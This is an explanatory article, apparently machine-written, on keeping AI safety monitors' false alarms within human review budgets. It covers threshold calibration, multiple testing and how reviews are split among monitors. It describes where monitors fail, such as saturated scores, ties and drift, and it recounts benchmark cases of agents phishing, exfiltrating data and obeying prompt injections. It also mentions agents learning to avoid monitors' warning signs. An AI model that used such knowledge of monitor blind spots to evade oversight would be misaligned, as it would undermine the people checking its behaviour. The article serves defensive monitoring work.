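# Alert budgets and false-alarm control across many AI safety monitors

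## Monitors, alerts and why false alarms add up

Alert budgeting means tuning automatic safety checks so that they raise no more alerts than people have time to investigate. Companies that deploy AI systems, especially agents that read email, run code and call other software, monitor those systems with several checks at once. Every check sometimes raises an alert on harmless activity. One check's false alarms may be tolerable, but the false alarms from all the checks enter the same queue every day, and reviewers can read only so many cases. The methods for dealing with this problem come mostly from two older branches of statistics. Multiple testing concerns the errors that arise when someone tests many hypotheses together, and change detection concerns noticing promptly when the behavior of a data stream changes.

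### From a score to a review

A monitor is any automatic check that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs, internal activations or actions for signs of harm. Some monitors are classifiers, which developers train on labelled examples to score input or output text. Others are activation probes, small models that score the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. A probe is often little more than a weighted sum of these numbers, and it needs little extra compute because the main model has already computed them. A model-based reviewer is a second language model with written instructions to judge what an agent did.

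Developers often chain these monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe passed on about 5.5% of production traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar system for Google's models, with a probe backed by a prompted language model that takes more compute to run.

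A session is one complete conversation or agent run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a harmful one. At message 14 the agent drafts an email to trick people into giving up their passwords, and at message 25 it decides to send it. It then uses passwords from the replies to get into an account, and at message 68 it emails the stolen data to the attacker. Suppose a monitor scores each of the agent's messages from 1 to 10 and has an alert threshold of 7. If it gives the draft a 4 and the decision to send an 8 (these scores are invented), the alert comes at message 25, when the score first crosses the threshold. Later messages may score 9 or 10, but the team still counts one alert for the session. If the team passes the alert to a human reviewer, it becomes an escalation and uses one review. The number of escalations the team can review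 in a given period is its escalation budget.

A person who reviews a flag may find nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the developer documentation for a monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions, says that a flag marks actions that need review and does not establish that the agent went against its instructions. It also says that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

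### How a red-team signal differs

A red-team signal is a claim from adversarial testing that a model shows a harmful behaviour. It takes up time from the same reviewers as monitor alerts, but its failure rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because the testers choose the inputs and ordinary use contains few such prompts, or none. If a model shows the behaviour on 30 of 100 attack prompts, 30% is the failure rate among the attacks the testers chose.

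*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats test results of this kind as conditional probabilities and multiplies them by an estimate of how common each type of request is: calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use. If requests like the 100 attack prompts make up one session in 50,000, a service with 100,000 sessions a day would average two such requests and 0.6 harmful responses a day. The accuracy of this figure depends on the prevalence estimate, and the calculation assumes that real attackers phrase their requests about as skilfully as the testers did. The paper does not claim that the method gives a precise risk estimate.

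The two kinds of rate can differ widely, as they do for the Anthropic system. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts. Its 0.05% flag rate on production traffic is the share of queries it refused, whether or not they were harmful. Neither figure measures the share of real sessions that are harmful.

### A running example

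For example, a team might oversee 100,000 agent sessions a day, 10 of them harmful. Four monitors score every session: a classifier on inputs, a classifier on outputs, an activation probe and a model-based reviewer of actions. The team can do 20 human reviews a day.

Suppose each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it raises an alert on 1% of harmless sessions. With 99,990 harmless sessions a day, each monitor raises about 1,000 false alerts a day. If the monitors err independently, the probability that none of the four flags a given harmless session is 0.99⁴, or 96.06%. Together they flag the remaining 3.94%, which is about 3,940 harmless sessions a day, when only 20 reviews are available.

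The independence assumption is doubtful for monitors that share training data. The total would be about 4,000 if no two of the four monitors ever erred on the same session, and about 1,000 if all four always erred on the same ones. Overlap can therefore reduce the total by a factor of four at most, to a number that is still 50 times the budget. *Constitutional Classifiers++* provides some evidence on overlap, reporting that the scores of a probe and a classifier correlated less than those of two classifiers. That comparison used jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), so it is better evidence about which attacks the monitors miss together than about which harmless sessions they flag together.

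If all 20 reviews in the daily budget went to false alerts, the combined false-alarm rate across the 99,990 harmless sessions would be about 0.02%. Split evenly, that allows each monitor a rate of 0.005%, or five false alerts a day. But it leaves no reviews for harmful sessions. If the monitors caught all 10 of those, only 10 reviews would remain for false alerts, and the combined rate could be no higher than about 0.01%.

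These are much lower rates than researchers usually test. Pramod and colleagues note that a team should set the threshold by how many false positives it can review, and they report detection with up to 10% of benign sessions flagged. At 10%, the example would produce 10,000 false alerts a day. The Anthropic system's 0.05% flag rate, if it carried over to sessions, would still produce 50 a day.

### Recall, precision and rare harm

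Recall is the share of harmful sessions on which a monitor raises an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are true. With π for the share of sessions that are harmful, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

In the example, π is 0.0001. A monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 8 harmful sessions and flags about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.8%. With the same recall and a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, precision would be 8 in 28, or 29%. In practice recall would fall, because a higher threshold also misses more harmful sessions. People who look only at recall and the false-alarm rate tend to expect much higher precision than they get, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

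Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the attack rate affects the precision of detectors that score finished agent sessions and send suspicious ones to an analyst. Precision is the share of alerts that are true. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They recomputed precision at an attack rate of 2%. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning a randomly chosen attacked session outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time, but its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. That precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on how many of the harmless sessions looked suspicious. AlignmentCheck, a published model-based reviewer, ranked sessions better on a different benchmark (AUROC 0.930) but still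 had a precision of only 0.096 when it ran on an open model.

A prevalence of 2% is high compared with the example, where one session in 10,000 is harmful. If the first detector kept its recall and false-alarm rate there, it would raise roughly 2,500 false alerts for every true one. This is a harsh comparison, because the detector's threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, not to limit false alarms. But it shows that a detector with a good AUROC can still fill a queue with false alerts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, assumed a prevalence of 8%, four times as high. It set what it called lenient limits, at most 25% of cases missed and a precision of at least 70%, and concluded that no monitor it tested had the balance needed for deployment.

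### Four ways to count false alerts

Statisticians describe the same problem using a null hypothesis, which is the assumption that nothing is wrong. For example, it might be that this session is harmless, or that this monitor's flags are arriving at their normal rate. A p-value is the probability of getting evidence at least as extreme as what was observed if the null hypothesis is true. More exactly, a valid p-value P satisfies Pr(P ≤ x) ≤ x for every x between 0 and 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017, *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*). Alerting whenever P ≤ 0.01 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%.

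In the example, when one monitor with 80% recall flags sessions at the 0.01 level, more than 99% of the sessions it flags are harmless. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean a 1% chance that the session is harmless.

One might want to limit any of several error measures across a collection of tests. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) defines the usual ones. Here N is the number of alerts and V is the number of false alerts. The last column gives the values for one day of the running example, with a combined false-alarm rate of 0.02% and 8 of the 10 harmful sessions caught.

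| Measure | Definition | The team's question | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate (FWER) | Probability that V ≥ 1 | How likely is even one false alert? | Almost 1 |
| Per-family error rate (PFER) | Expected value of V | How many reviews will false alerts use up? | 20 |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | Expected value of V / max(N, 1) | What share of the alerts will be false? | About 0.71 |
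| Average run length (ARL) | Expected time to the first false alarm if nothing ever changes | How long does a quiet system stay quiet? | 5,000 sessions, or 72 minutes |

FWER suits decisions where a single false alert has serious consequences, such as the automatic shutdown of a product. It is usually too strict for a review queue, because a team with 20 reviews a day has already accepted that some will go to harmless sessions. PFER matches the budget directly because it is the expected number of false alerts.

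FDR limits the proportion of alerts that are false but doesn't cap the number of false alerts. An FDR of 10% is compatible with 2 false alerts out of 20 in a day, or with 200 out of 2,000, and those 200 alone would fill the queue ten times over. The maximum in the denominator only makes the ratio zero on a day without alerts. On a day without harmful sessions, every alert is false, so the ratio is one if there are any alerts, and FDR equals FWER.

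ARL is a measure from change detection, where the null hypothesis is about a stream, meaning the sequence of scores from one monitor on one product or workload. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, note that keeping each stream's ARL above a set level roughly controls the number of false alarms across all streams over a given period. They think limiting the share of detections that are false might be more useful in practice. For a team that can review only 20 alerts, though, the number of false alarms matters first.

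### Checking again counts as another test

Many monitors score an agent after every step, rather than once per session as assumed so far, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates the effect for activation probes. If each check has false-alarm rate p and the checks err independently, the probability of at least one alarm in n checks on a harmless session is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This is the same formula as for several monitors, with checks in place of monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per check, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is 22.6% with 5 checks, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20.

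Without independence, the session's rate can lie anywhere from p up to np (or 1, if np is larger), so 10 checks at 5% could mean 5% or 50%. Gao concludes that a false-alarm rate measured per row of a dataset does not determine the rate per task, and that more data of the same kind will not fix this. The unit also matters when reading published figures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts per action, so a false-positive rate of 0.01 gives 10,000 expected false alarms in a million benign actions, however few sessions those actions belong to. In the running example, a monitor that checks every session 20 times and may flag only 0.005% of harmless sessions needs a false-alarm rate of about one in 400,000 per check to guarantee that it stays within its limit.

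False alarms also accumulate over days. Suppose the team tests once a day whether a stream's rate of flagged sessions is normal, and alerts when P ≤ 0.05. If nothing is wrong, the team should expect up to 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If the p-values are exact and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in that time is 79%, and the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is 20 days.

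In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, an ICLR workshop paper, Singh (2026) ran a simulated 30-day experiment of this sort. A drift detector compares incoming data with a reference set and raises an alarm when the two seem to differ. The data came from Adult Income, a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 features. For each simulated day, Singh drew a batch of 50 to 500 rows at random from the reference data, so every alarm was false. Singh ran each setting five times, and the table gives the average number of days out of 30 with a false alarm.

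| Detector | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index (compares shares in ten bins) | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial validation (trains a classifier to tell new data from old) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

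The population stability index did so badly because its usual alarm threshold, 0.2, is the same for every batch size. A batch of 50 rows split into ten bins has about five rows per bin, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. With batches of 300 rows or more, the index raised almost no false alarms.

A detector that raises few false alarms may also miss real drift. When Singh shifted the age feature by 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, while maximum mean discrepancy, which had raised the fewest alarms on small batches, never raised one. The three detectors at the bottom of the table also raised alarms less often than the 1.5 days in 30 expected from an exact 5% test, possibly because each batch was drawn from the reference data. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed alarm level fails on small batches, but weaker evidence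 of how fast a well-calibrated test's errors accumulate. It also used census records and did not test any AI monitors.

### The Bonferroni correction and what it costs

The oldest remedy is to run each of N tests at level α/N, which keeps the chance of any false alert to at most α. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and N terms of at most α/N add up to at most α. This argument doesn't assume independence, so the correction holds however the monitors' errors overlap. It also keeps PFER, the expected number of false alerts, to at most α. The even split of 0.02% into four shares of 0.005% used the same division with a looser target.

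Four monitors that each check 100,000 sessions a day run 400,000 tests. Dividing a 5% limit on the chance of any false alert that day equally among them gives each test a false-alarm limit of 0.05/400,000, or one in eight million. This is 400 times stricter than the 0.005% that the review budget allows.

Lowering the false-alarm rate means missing more harmful sessions, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how many. Suppose one monitor's scores on harmless sessions follow a standard normal distribution, and its scores on harmful sessions follow the same curve moved up by four standard deviations. Its AUROC would be 0.998, better than any detector mentioned above. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would catch 9.5 of the 10 harmful sessions on an average day, along with 1,000 false alerts. At 0.005%, it would catch 5.4, with five false alerts. At the strict Bonferroni level, it would catch 1.2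 and raise a false alert about once in 80 days.

Ramdas and colleagues likewise complain that methods that divide a fixed error allowance among many tests typically make very few discoveries. The tables in Singh's paper do not support its similar claim that the correction reduced false alarms but also reduced sensitivity. They list identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction for every test and batch size, and give no detection rates for the corrected versions. The corrected level is also wrong. It is about 0.007, but 0.05 divided by 14 features is 0.0036. The case that the correction reduces sensitivity therefore rests on arithmetic, which needs no experiment. A stricter threshold can never catch more harmful cases, and how many more it misses depends on how far the harmful scores stand out from the highest harmless ones.

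## Setting one monitor's threshold to a false-alarm limit

A stricter threshold misses more harm, so a team wants the least strict one that its reviewers can cope with. Let F(t) be a monitor's false-alarm rate at threshold t, R(t) its recall, and α the highest false-alarm rate the team can afford. The problem is then to

maximise R(t) subject to F(t) ≤ α.

Raising t never increases F or R, so the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps F within α. In the running example, splitting the budget evenly gives each monitor an α of 0.005%, or five false alerts a day. Gao notes that a team could instead assign a value to each detection and a penalty to each false alarm, and maximise total value minus total penalty. The team would have to estimate both numbers, whereas a limit only requires it to know how many cases it can review.

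The constraint applies only to harmless sessions, so a team can set the threshold without any examples of harm, as Pramod and colleagues point out. This helps when only 10 sessions in 100,000 are harmful. But it means the limit doesn't guarantee any level of recall, because a monitor that never raises an alert also satisfies it.

### Conformal calibration

The team doesn't know F. It only has scores from a sample of harmless sessions, and a threshold that looks fine on the sample may do worse on new sessions. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing the threshold that allows for the size of the sample. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, use it for a monitor that predicts, partway through an agent's run, whether the run will fail. Applied to harmless sessions, their recipe is:

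1. Finish training the monitor and freeze it.
2. Collect n harmless sessions that played no part in the training, and record the highest score the monitor gives at any point in each one.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Freeze that score as the threshold, and raise an alert only when a new session scores strictly above it.

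If k comes out larger than n, no score is high enough, and the monitor has to stay silent.

The n + 1 in the formula corrects for sample size. Suppose the team has ten harmless sessions and a limit of 10%. The formula gives k = ⌈9.9⌉ = 10, so the threshold is the highest of the ten scores. A new harmless session scores above it only if its score is the highest of all eleven, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 11, or 9%. With n in place of n + 1, k would be 9, and the threshold would be the second-highest score, which one of the ten sessions exceeds. A new session would then cause a false alarm if its score were one of the two highest of the eleven, and the chance of that is 2 in 11, or 18%. In general, the chance of a false alarm is at most (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1), which never exceeds α.

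This argument assumes the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable. The scores can have any distribution, and the monitor need not be accurate. But exchangeability fails if the monitor trained on the calibration sessions, because it may give them unusually low scores. It also fails if the team tries several monitors on the same sessions and keeps the one with the most convenient threshold, or if the harmless traffic changes after calibration.

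The calibration set must also match the team's definition of harmless. Pramod and colleagues built conversations in which the agent refuses just when it would otherwise have started to do harm, and counted alerts on them as false alarms. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of these conversations on most of the models tested, although the false-alarm limit was 10%. A team that treats refused attacks as harmless should therefore include them in the calibration set, in about the proportion they occur.

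### How many harmless sessions a limit needs

Position k can't be larger than n, so n determines the lowest limit a team can set. Rearranging (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n gives α ≥ 1/(n + 1). With 99 harmless sessions, the lowest limit is 1%. A limit of 0.005%, or one in 20,000, needs at least 19,999 harmless sessions, and with exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them.

The service in the running example handles 20,000 sessions in about five hours, but about two sessions in an unfiltered sample of that size will be harmful. If one of those gets the highest score, it sets the threshold. False alarms will stay within the limit, but the monitor will miss any attack that scores lower. Someone should read the highest-scoring sessions before the team adopts the threshold.

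Another reason to collect more than the minimum is that the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn, but the team draws only one and may use the resulting threshold for months. If the n calibration sessions are independent, no scores tie and the threshold is the top score, the probability that the monitor's true false-alarm rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ⁿ. For n = 19,999, the monitor has a 37% chance of averaging more than five false alerts a day, a 14% chance of more than ten and a 5% chance of more than fifteen.

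PrefixGuard set a 10% false-alarm limit for six versions of its main monitor on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. Each version looked a different number of steps ahead. On test data, the versions raised false alarms on 10.8–13.1% of successful runs. All six used the same calibration and test runs, so their overshoots are closer to one chance result than to six separate ones. With 718 successful runs for calibration and another 718 for testing, chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points.

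Gao uses a stricter rule than limiting the average false-alarm rate to α. A threshold qualifies only if a 95% upper confidence bound on its true false-alarm rate, computed from the particular calibration set, is at most α. For any threshold to qualify, the calibration set must contain n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − α) sessions, about three times as many as the average-rate rule needs. The sessions must also be independent, not just exchangeable.

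| False-alarm limit | Harmless sessions for an average guarantee | Harmless sessions for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.02% | 4,999 | 14,978 |
| 0.005% | 19,999 | 59,914 |

The extra confidence lowers recall. With 99,999 harmless sessions and a limit of 0.005%, the average guarantee puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score, and the 95% rule puts it at the second-highest. The team would then expect two false alerts per 100,000 harmless sessions instead of five, and would miss the harmful sessions that score between the two thresholds.

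*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati et al., 2026) tested a 95% confidence guarantee on an agent that operates a desktop computer. The monitor keeps a running total of signs of trouble, such as unexpected screen changes and phrases like "going in circles". An alert counts as a false alarm if the run ends in success. The researchers divided 290 successful runs into three parts, one each for fitting the monitor, setting the threshold and measuring false alarms, and repeated this with 200 different divisions. At a 10% limit, the measured false-alarm rate averaged 5.6% and exceeded 10% in 4.5% of the divisions, close to the 5% allowed. The monitor caught 41% of failed runs.

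This is reasonable evidence that the method works when the calibration and test runs come from the same source. Every division reused the same 290 runs, so the evidence is weaker than 200 separate experiments would provide.

### Why a good AUROC can hide a poor threshold

Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the fraction of all pairs of one harmful and one harmless session in which the harmful session scores higher. In most of those pairs, the harmless session scores far from the threshold. At a 5% false-alarm limit, only the highest-scoring harmless sessions affect where the threshold is set.

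For example, suppose every harmful session scores higher than 92% of harmless sessions and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is high, at 0.92. But a 5% false-alarm limit puts the threshold above every harmful session's score, so the monitor catches none of them.

Gao found something close to this in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the text that tools return to an agent contains malicious instructions. The probes read the model's activations after the agent received this text and predicted whether it would carry out the instructions. One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions on at least one attempt. At the 10% limit, it detected four.

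Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compared single attempts, while each case covered up to ten attempts at the same task and counted as detected only if the probe's highest score among them crossed the threshold. There were also fewer cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. The result therefore shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still detect no cases, but not how often this happens.

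Probes did better on two other datasets, one of high-stakes messages and one of requests that a model might refuse. Monitors that combined activations with text features had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935. At the 5% limit, they caught 64% of the target cases in the first dataset and 72% in the second, compared with 38% and 61% for text features alone. Neither combined monitor reached the 80% that Gao required.

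A monitor with a higher AUROC can perform worse at the chosen threshold. In an exploratory test on the refusal data, Gao trained a monitor only for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit its recall rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, and a version aimed at 5% did much worse, with recall falling from 72% to 57%. The test is therefore weak evidence for the training method, but it shows that a team ranking monitors by AUROC can pick the wrong one. Teams should compare monitors by their recall at the limit they plan to use. Even Gao's 5% limit is 1,000 times looser than the 0.005% in the running example, so a team can't use these recall figures to predict recall there.

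### When too many sessions share the top score

Some monitors have no useful threshold that meets the false-alarm limit. Many model-based reviewers score sessions from 1 to 10, and if 3% of harmless sessions get a 10, any threshold that flags anything flags at least 3% of them. Pramod and colleagues call this minimum false-alarm rate the saturation floor. In the running example, a reviewer that gives its top score to one harmless session in 1,000 would raise 100 false alerts a day at its strictest setting, but the limit is five.

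Pramod and colleagues found much higher minimum false-alarm rates. They tested monitors on prompt injections, in which a tool result contains a malicious instruction, with a false-alarm limit of 10%. The lowest achievable rate was 63% for one monitor and 86% for another. Both judged the content of the conversation, which included the malicious instruction whether or not the agent followed it. When the researchers had the first monitor judge the agent's latest action instead, it caught 99.7% of the attacks within the limit. Adjusting the threshold alone could not have achieved this.

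Ties also kept many of the monitors that Huang and colleagues built for comparison with their main one from raising alerts. These were finite-state machines, which move between a small number of states as an agent works. Each state has one risk score, and a run's highest score is that of the riskiest state it visits, so many runs tie. At a 10% false-alarm limit, 25 of the 48 machines raised no alert on any test run.

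One example is a related set of machines tested on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks. There were 136 successful runs for calibration, so k = ⌈137 × 0.9⌉ = 124, and at most 12 runs could score above the threshold. But in every machine, between 15 and 62 of these runs reached the riskiest state. A threshold low enough to flag that state would flag more than 12 runs, so the rule put the threshold above every score the machine could give.

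The main monitor's scores were almost all different, and it caught 51–66% of failed runs on the same data. Giving the machines more states also helped. On another benchmark, the number of machines that raised no alerts fell from 13 of 24 to 1 of 24 as the average number of states rose from around a dozen to more than 80.

A dashboard that shows only false alarms would make a monitor that never raises an alert look excellent. In one of Gao's tests, the monitor raised no alerts because calibration had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few to support a 10% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence. Gao recorded that the monitor had no valid threshold and did not count the zero false alarms as a success.

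### Tokens, steps and sessions

A 5% false-alarm limit is much looser when it applies to tokens than when it applies to sessions. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied probes that score every token, or piece of a word, as a model writes it, to warn of repetition loops, in which the model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm anywhere. They calculated that an alarm going off at random could flag only about one token in 10,000 and still meet this limit. If they had allowed alarms on 5% of tokens instead, a random alarm would have flagged about 25 tokens in a 500-token response, and practically every response would have raised an alarm.

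Setting the limit per response worked well on new prompts from the same sources, where the probes' false-alarm rates were between 4.5% and 5.6%. For agents, the limit can be set per session by recording each session's highest score, as in the calibration recipe above. The threshold can then usually be lower than under the worst-case limit of one false alarm in 400,000 checks, because that limit allows for every false alarm falling in a different session, and the highest scores reflect how often several fall in the same one.

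The drawback is that a longer session has more chances to reach a high score. If a new version of an agent takes twice as many steps, more harmless sessions may cross the threshold even though no single step looks more suspicious.

Counting whole responses or sessions also hides when the alert arrives. In the study of repetition loops, a rule that only raised an alarm when a response hit the length limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models. It could never give advance warning, because by then the loop had used up all the remaining length. The simplest probes also had AUROCs above 0.99 on every model. On two models, their first alarm came before the loop began in 66% and 59% of the loops they detected, compared with 25% and 34% for random alarms. On the third model the figure was only 26%, and the typical first alarm came about 100 tokens after the loop started.

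Pramod and colleagues therefore keep the limit on false alarms but maximise a different quantity, counting a detection only if the first alert falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. In attacks where the user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, one monitor flagged 96% of harmful conversations at the 10% false-alarm limit, but its first alert fell inside this window in at most 17% of them. Most of the other alerts came too early. These early alerts may still be useful to a team that reviews sessions after they finish, but a monitor that stops the agent automatically would interrupt it before it had done anything wrong.

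### Uneven and changing workloads

A monitor can meet its overall false-alarm limit and still exceed that rate on one kind of task. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a text-based monitor raised two false alarms in 75 harmless cases, or 2.7%, which was within its 5% limit. Both came from tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to give a reliable rate for Slack, but false alarms can also concentrate in one group on a larger scale. In the running example, 5,000 of the 100,000 daily sessions might come from security researchers, whose ordinary work looks suspicious. If all five of a monitor's permitted false alerts fell on them, their rate would be 0.1%, 20 times the overall limit.

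The team could set a separate threshold for this group, but would then need 19,999 harmless sessions from that group alone. At 5,000 a day, collecting them would take four days, and collecting enough for the 95% guarantee would take twelve.

New tasks can also push the overall false-alarm rate above the limit. Two other monitors in the AgentDojo test, both with 10% limits, raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of harmless cases. Gao calculated that a rate of 18.7% or higher would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. They came from different user tasks, which may have broken exchangeability.

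Changes in the attacks don't affect the false-alarm guarantee. Kumar and colleagues point out that their guarantee depends only on successful runs, so it still holds if the failures change. If an agent learned to avoid the monitor's warning signs, the monitor's recall would fall, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary work would stay the same.

A change in the agent can also change how it does ordinary work. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor to runs in which a stronger model did the planning, its false-alarm rate tripled. At the 10% limit, the rate on the original runs was 6.6%, so tripling would bring it to about 20%. The AUROC also fell, to 0.717, though the monitor could still distinguish failures from successes somewhat. The stronger planner may not be the only cause. The runs of this kind that the paper describes were second attempts at tasks the original agent had failed,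 and harder tasks may produce more of the hesitation and repetition that the monitor detects.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a team should set a new threshold for each such regime, using successful runs from that regime. If the whole service in the running example switched to a new model at once, the team would need about five hours to collect enough harmless sessions for the average guarantee at 0.005%, and about 14 hours for the 95% guarantee. Until then, the old threshold would have no guarantee. Even if one monitor's false alerts only tripled, from 5 to 15 a day, they would take up most of the team's 20 reviews.

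## Dividing a fixed number of escalations among monitors

An equal split gives each of the four monitors in the running example five of the team's 20 daily reviews. This is easy to administer, but it ignores how likely each monitor's cases are to be harmful. If the output classifier's sixth-ranked case is more likely to be harmful than the activation probe's top-ranked one, the team finds more harm by moving a review from the probe to the classifier.

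### One ranked list

Suppose the team could put all 100,000 sessions into one list and review the top 20. The best order follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933. Let x be everything the monitors report about a session, such as its four scores. Let f₁(x) be the probability of x for a harmful session, and f₀(x) the probability of x for a harmless one. The likelihood ratio is L(x) = f₁(x)/f₀(x). Flagging the sessions with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest recall that any rule can achieve at the same false-alarm rate.

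The team's limit is on reviews rather than false alarms, which changes where it stops reading the list but not the order. If π is the share of sessions that are harmful, the probability that a session with scores x is harmful is

p(x) = πL(x) / (πL(x) + 1 − π).

This rises whenever L(x) rises, so sorting by either gives the same order. Reviewing from the top is best because swapping sessions would improve any other choice. If the team reviewed a session with a 10% chance of being harmful and skipped one with a 30% chance, swapping them would find 0.2 more harmful sessions on average for the same number of reviews.

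When only one session in 10,000 is harmful, only very strong evidence makes harm likely. A likelihood ratio of 100 means a 1% chance of harm, 1,000 means 9%, and 10,000 means 50%. Few single monitors provide evidence that strong, but two together might. If two monitors each give a session a likelihood ratio of 100 and their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 10,000. A team that treated the two alerts separately would see two cases with a 1% chance of harm instead of one with a 50% chance. If the monitors tend to make the same mistakes, multiplying overstates the evidence. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* tested the likelihood-ratio rule on combinations of AI monitors under a cost limit.

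Some harms are worse than others, so the team can give each session a severity s and sort by p × s. A session with a 5% chance of a harm rated 10 then comes before one with a 40% chance of a harm rated 1. To prioritize a language model's answers for review before users see them, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ranks the answers by r × c × h / q, where r is the probability that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is its impact and q is the cost of the review.

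Ranking cases by expected value per minute of review doesn't always give the best selection. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes left. One case takes 35 minutes and has an expected value of 0.42, and two others take 30 minutes each and have an expected value of 0.30 each. The 35-minute case ranks first, but reviewing it leaves too little time for either of the others. Reviewing the two 30-minute cases instead gives a total expected value of 0.60.

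### Separate queues

The team may not be able to build a single list, for example because each monitor sends its cases to a different reviewer. It then has to decide how many reviews each queue gets. Let Hᵢ(n) be the expected harm, weighted by severity, in monitor i's n highest-ranked cases. The team wants to

maximise H₁(n₁) + H₂(n₂) + H₃(n₃) + H₄(n₄) subject to n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ = 20.

If each monitor's cases get less valuable further down its queue, the team can assign reviews one at a time, always to the monitor whose next case has the highest expected value. The last review assigned to each monitor then finds about the same expected harm, because otherwise the team could find more by moving a review from one monitor to another. A monitor whose best case is below this level gets no reviews.

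In this example with invented figures, the team hands out its reviews in blocks of five. The table gives the expected number of harmful sessions in each block.

| Monitor | First five cases | Next five | Next five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | less | less |
| D | 0.3 | less | less |

Assume for now that no session appears twice among the cases reviewed. If the team reviews one block from each monitor, it finds 3.0 + 2.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 6.0 harmful sessions a day. Reviewing the four best blocks instead, the first two from A and the first two from B, raises that to 8.3. *Tradeoffs in Streaming Binary Classification under Limited Inspection Resources*, a 2021 paper on fraud detection, measures the share of frauds found at a given inspection capacity, the fraction of transactions that inspectors can examine. By that measure, the team finds 83% of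 harmful sessions instead of 60% at the same capacity of 0.02% of sessions.

The division also determines the thresholds. A's ten cases would include 5.5 false alerts on average and B's would include 6.2, so their false-alarm limits are about 0.0055% and 0.0062%. The team can then calibrate each threshold to its limit as before.

Now suppose C looks for a kind of harm five times as severe as the others. Its first block is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, more than any other block in the table. The best division becomes one block for A, two for B and one for C, with a total value of 10.3, compared with 8.3 for the old division. This assumes C's second block would find fewer than 0.36 harmful sessions, since otherwise it would displace B's second block. The team now finds 7.5 harmful sessions a day instead of 8.3, but those sessions include the more severe ones. The severity multiple doesn't have to be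 exact, because C's first block displaces A's second at any multiple above about 2.1.

### When the assumptions fail

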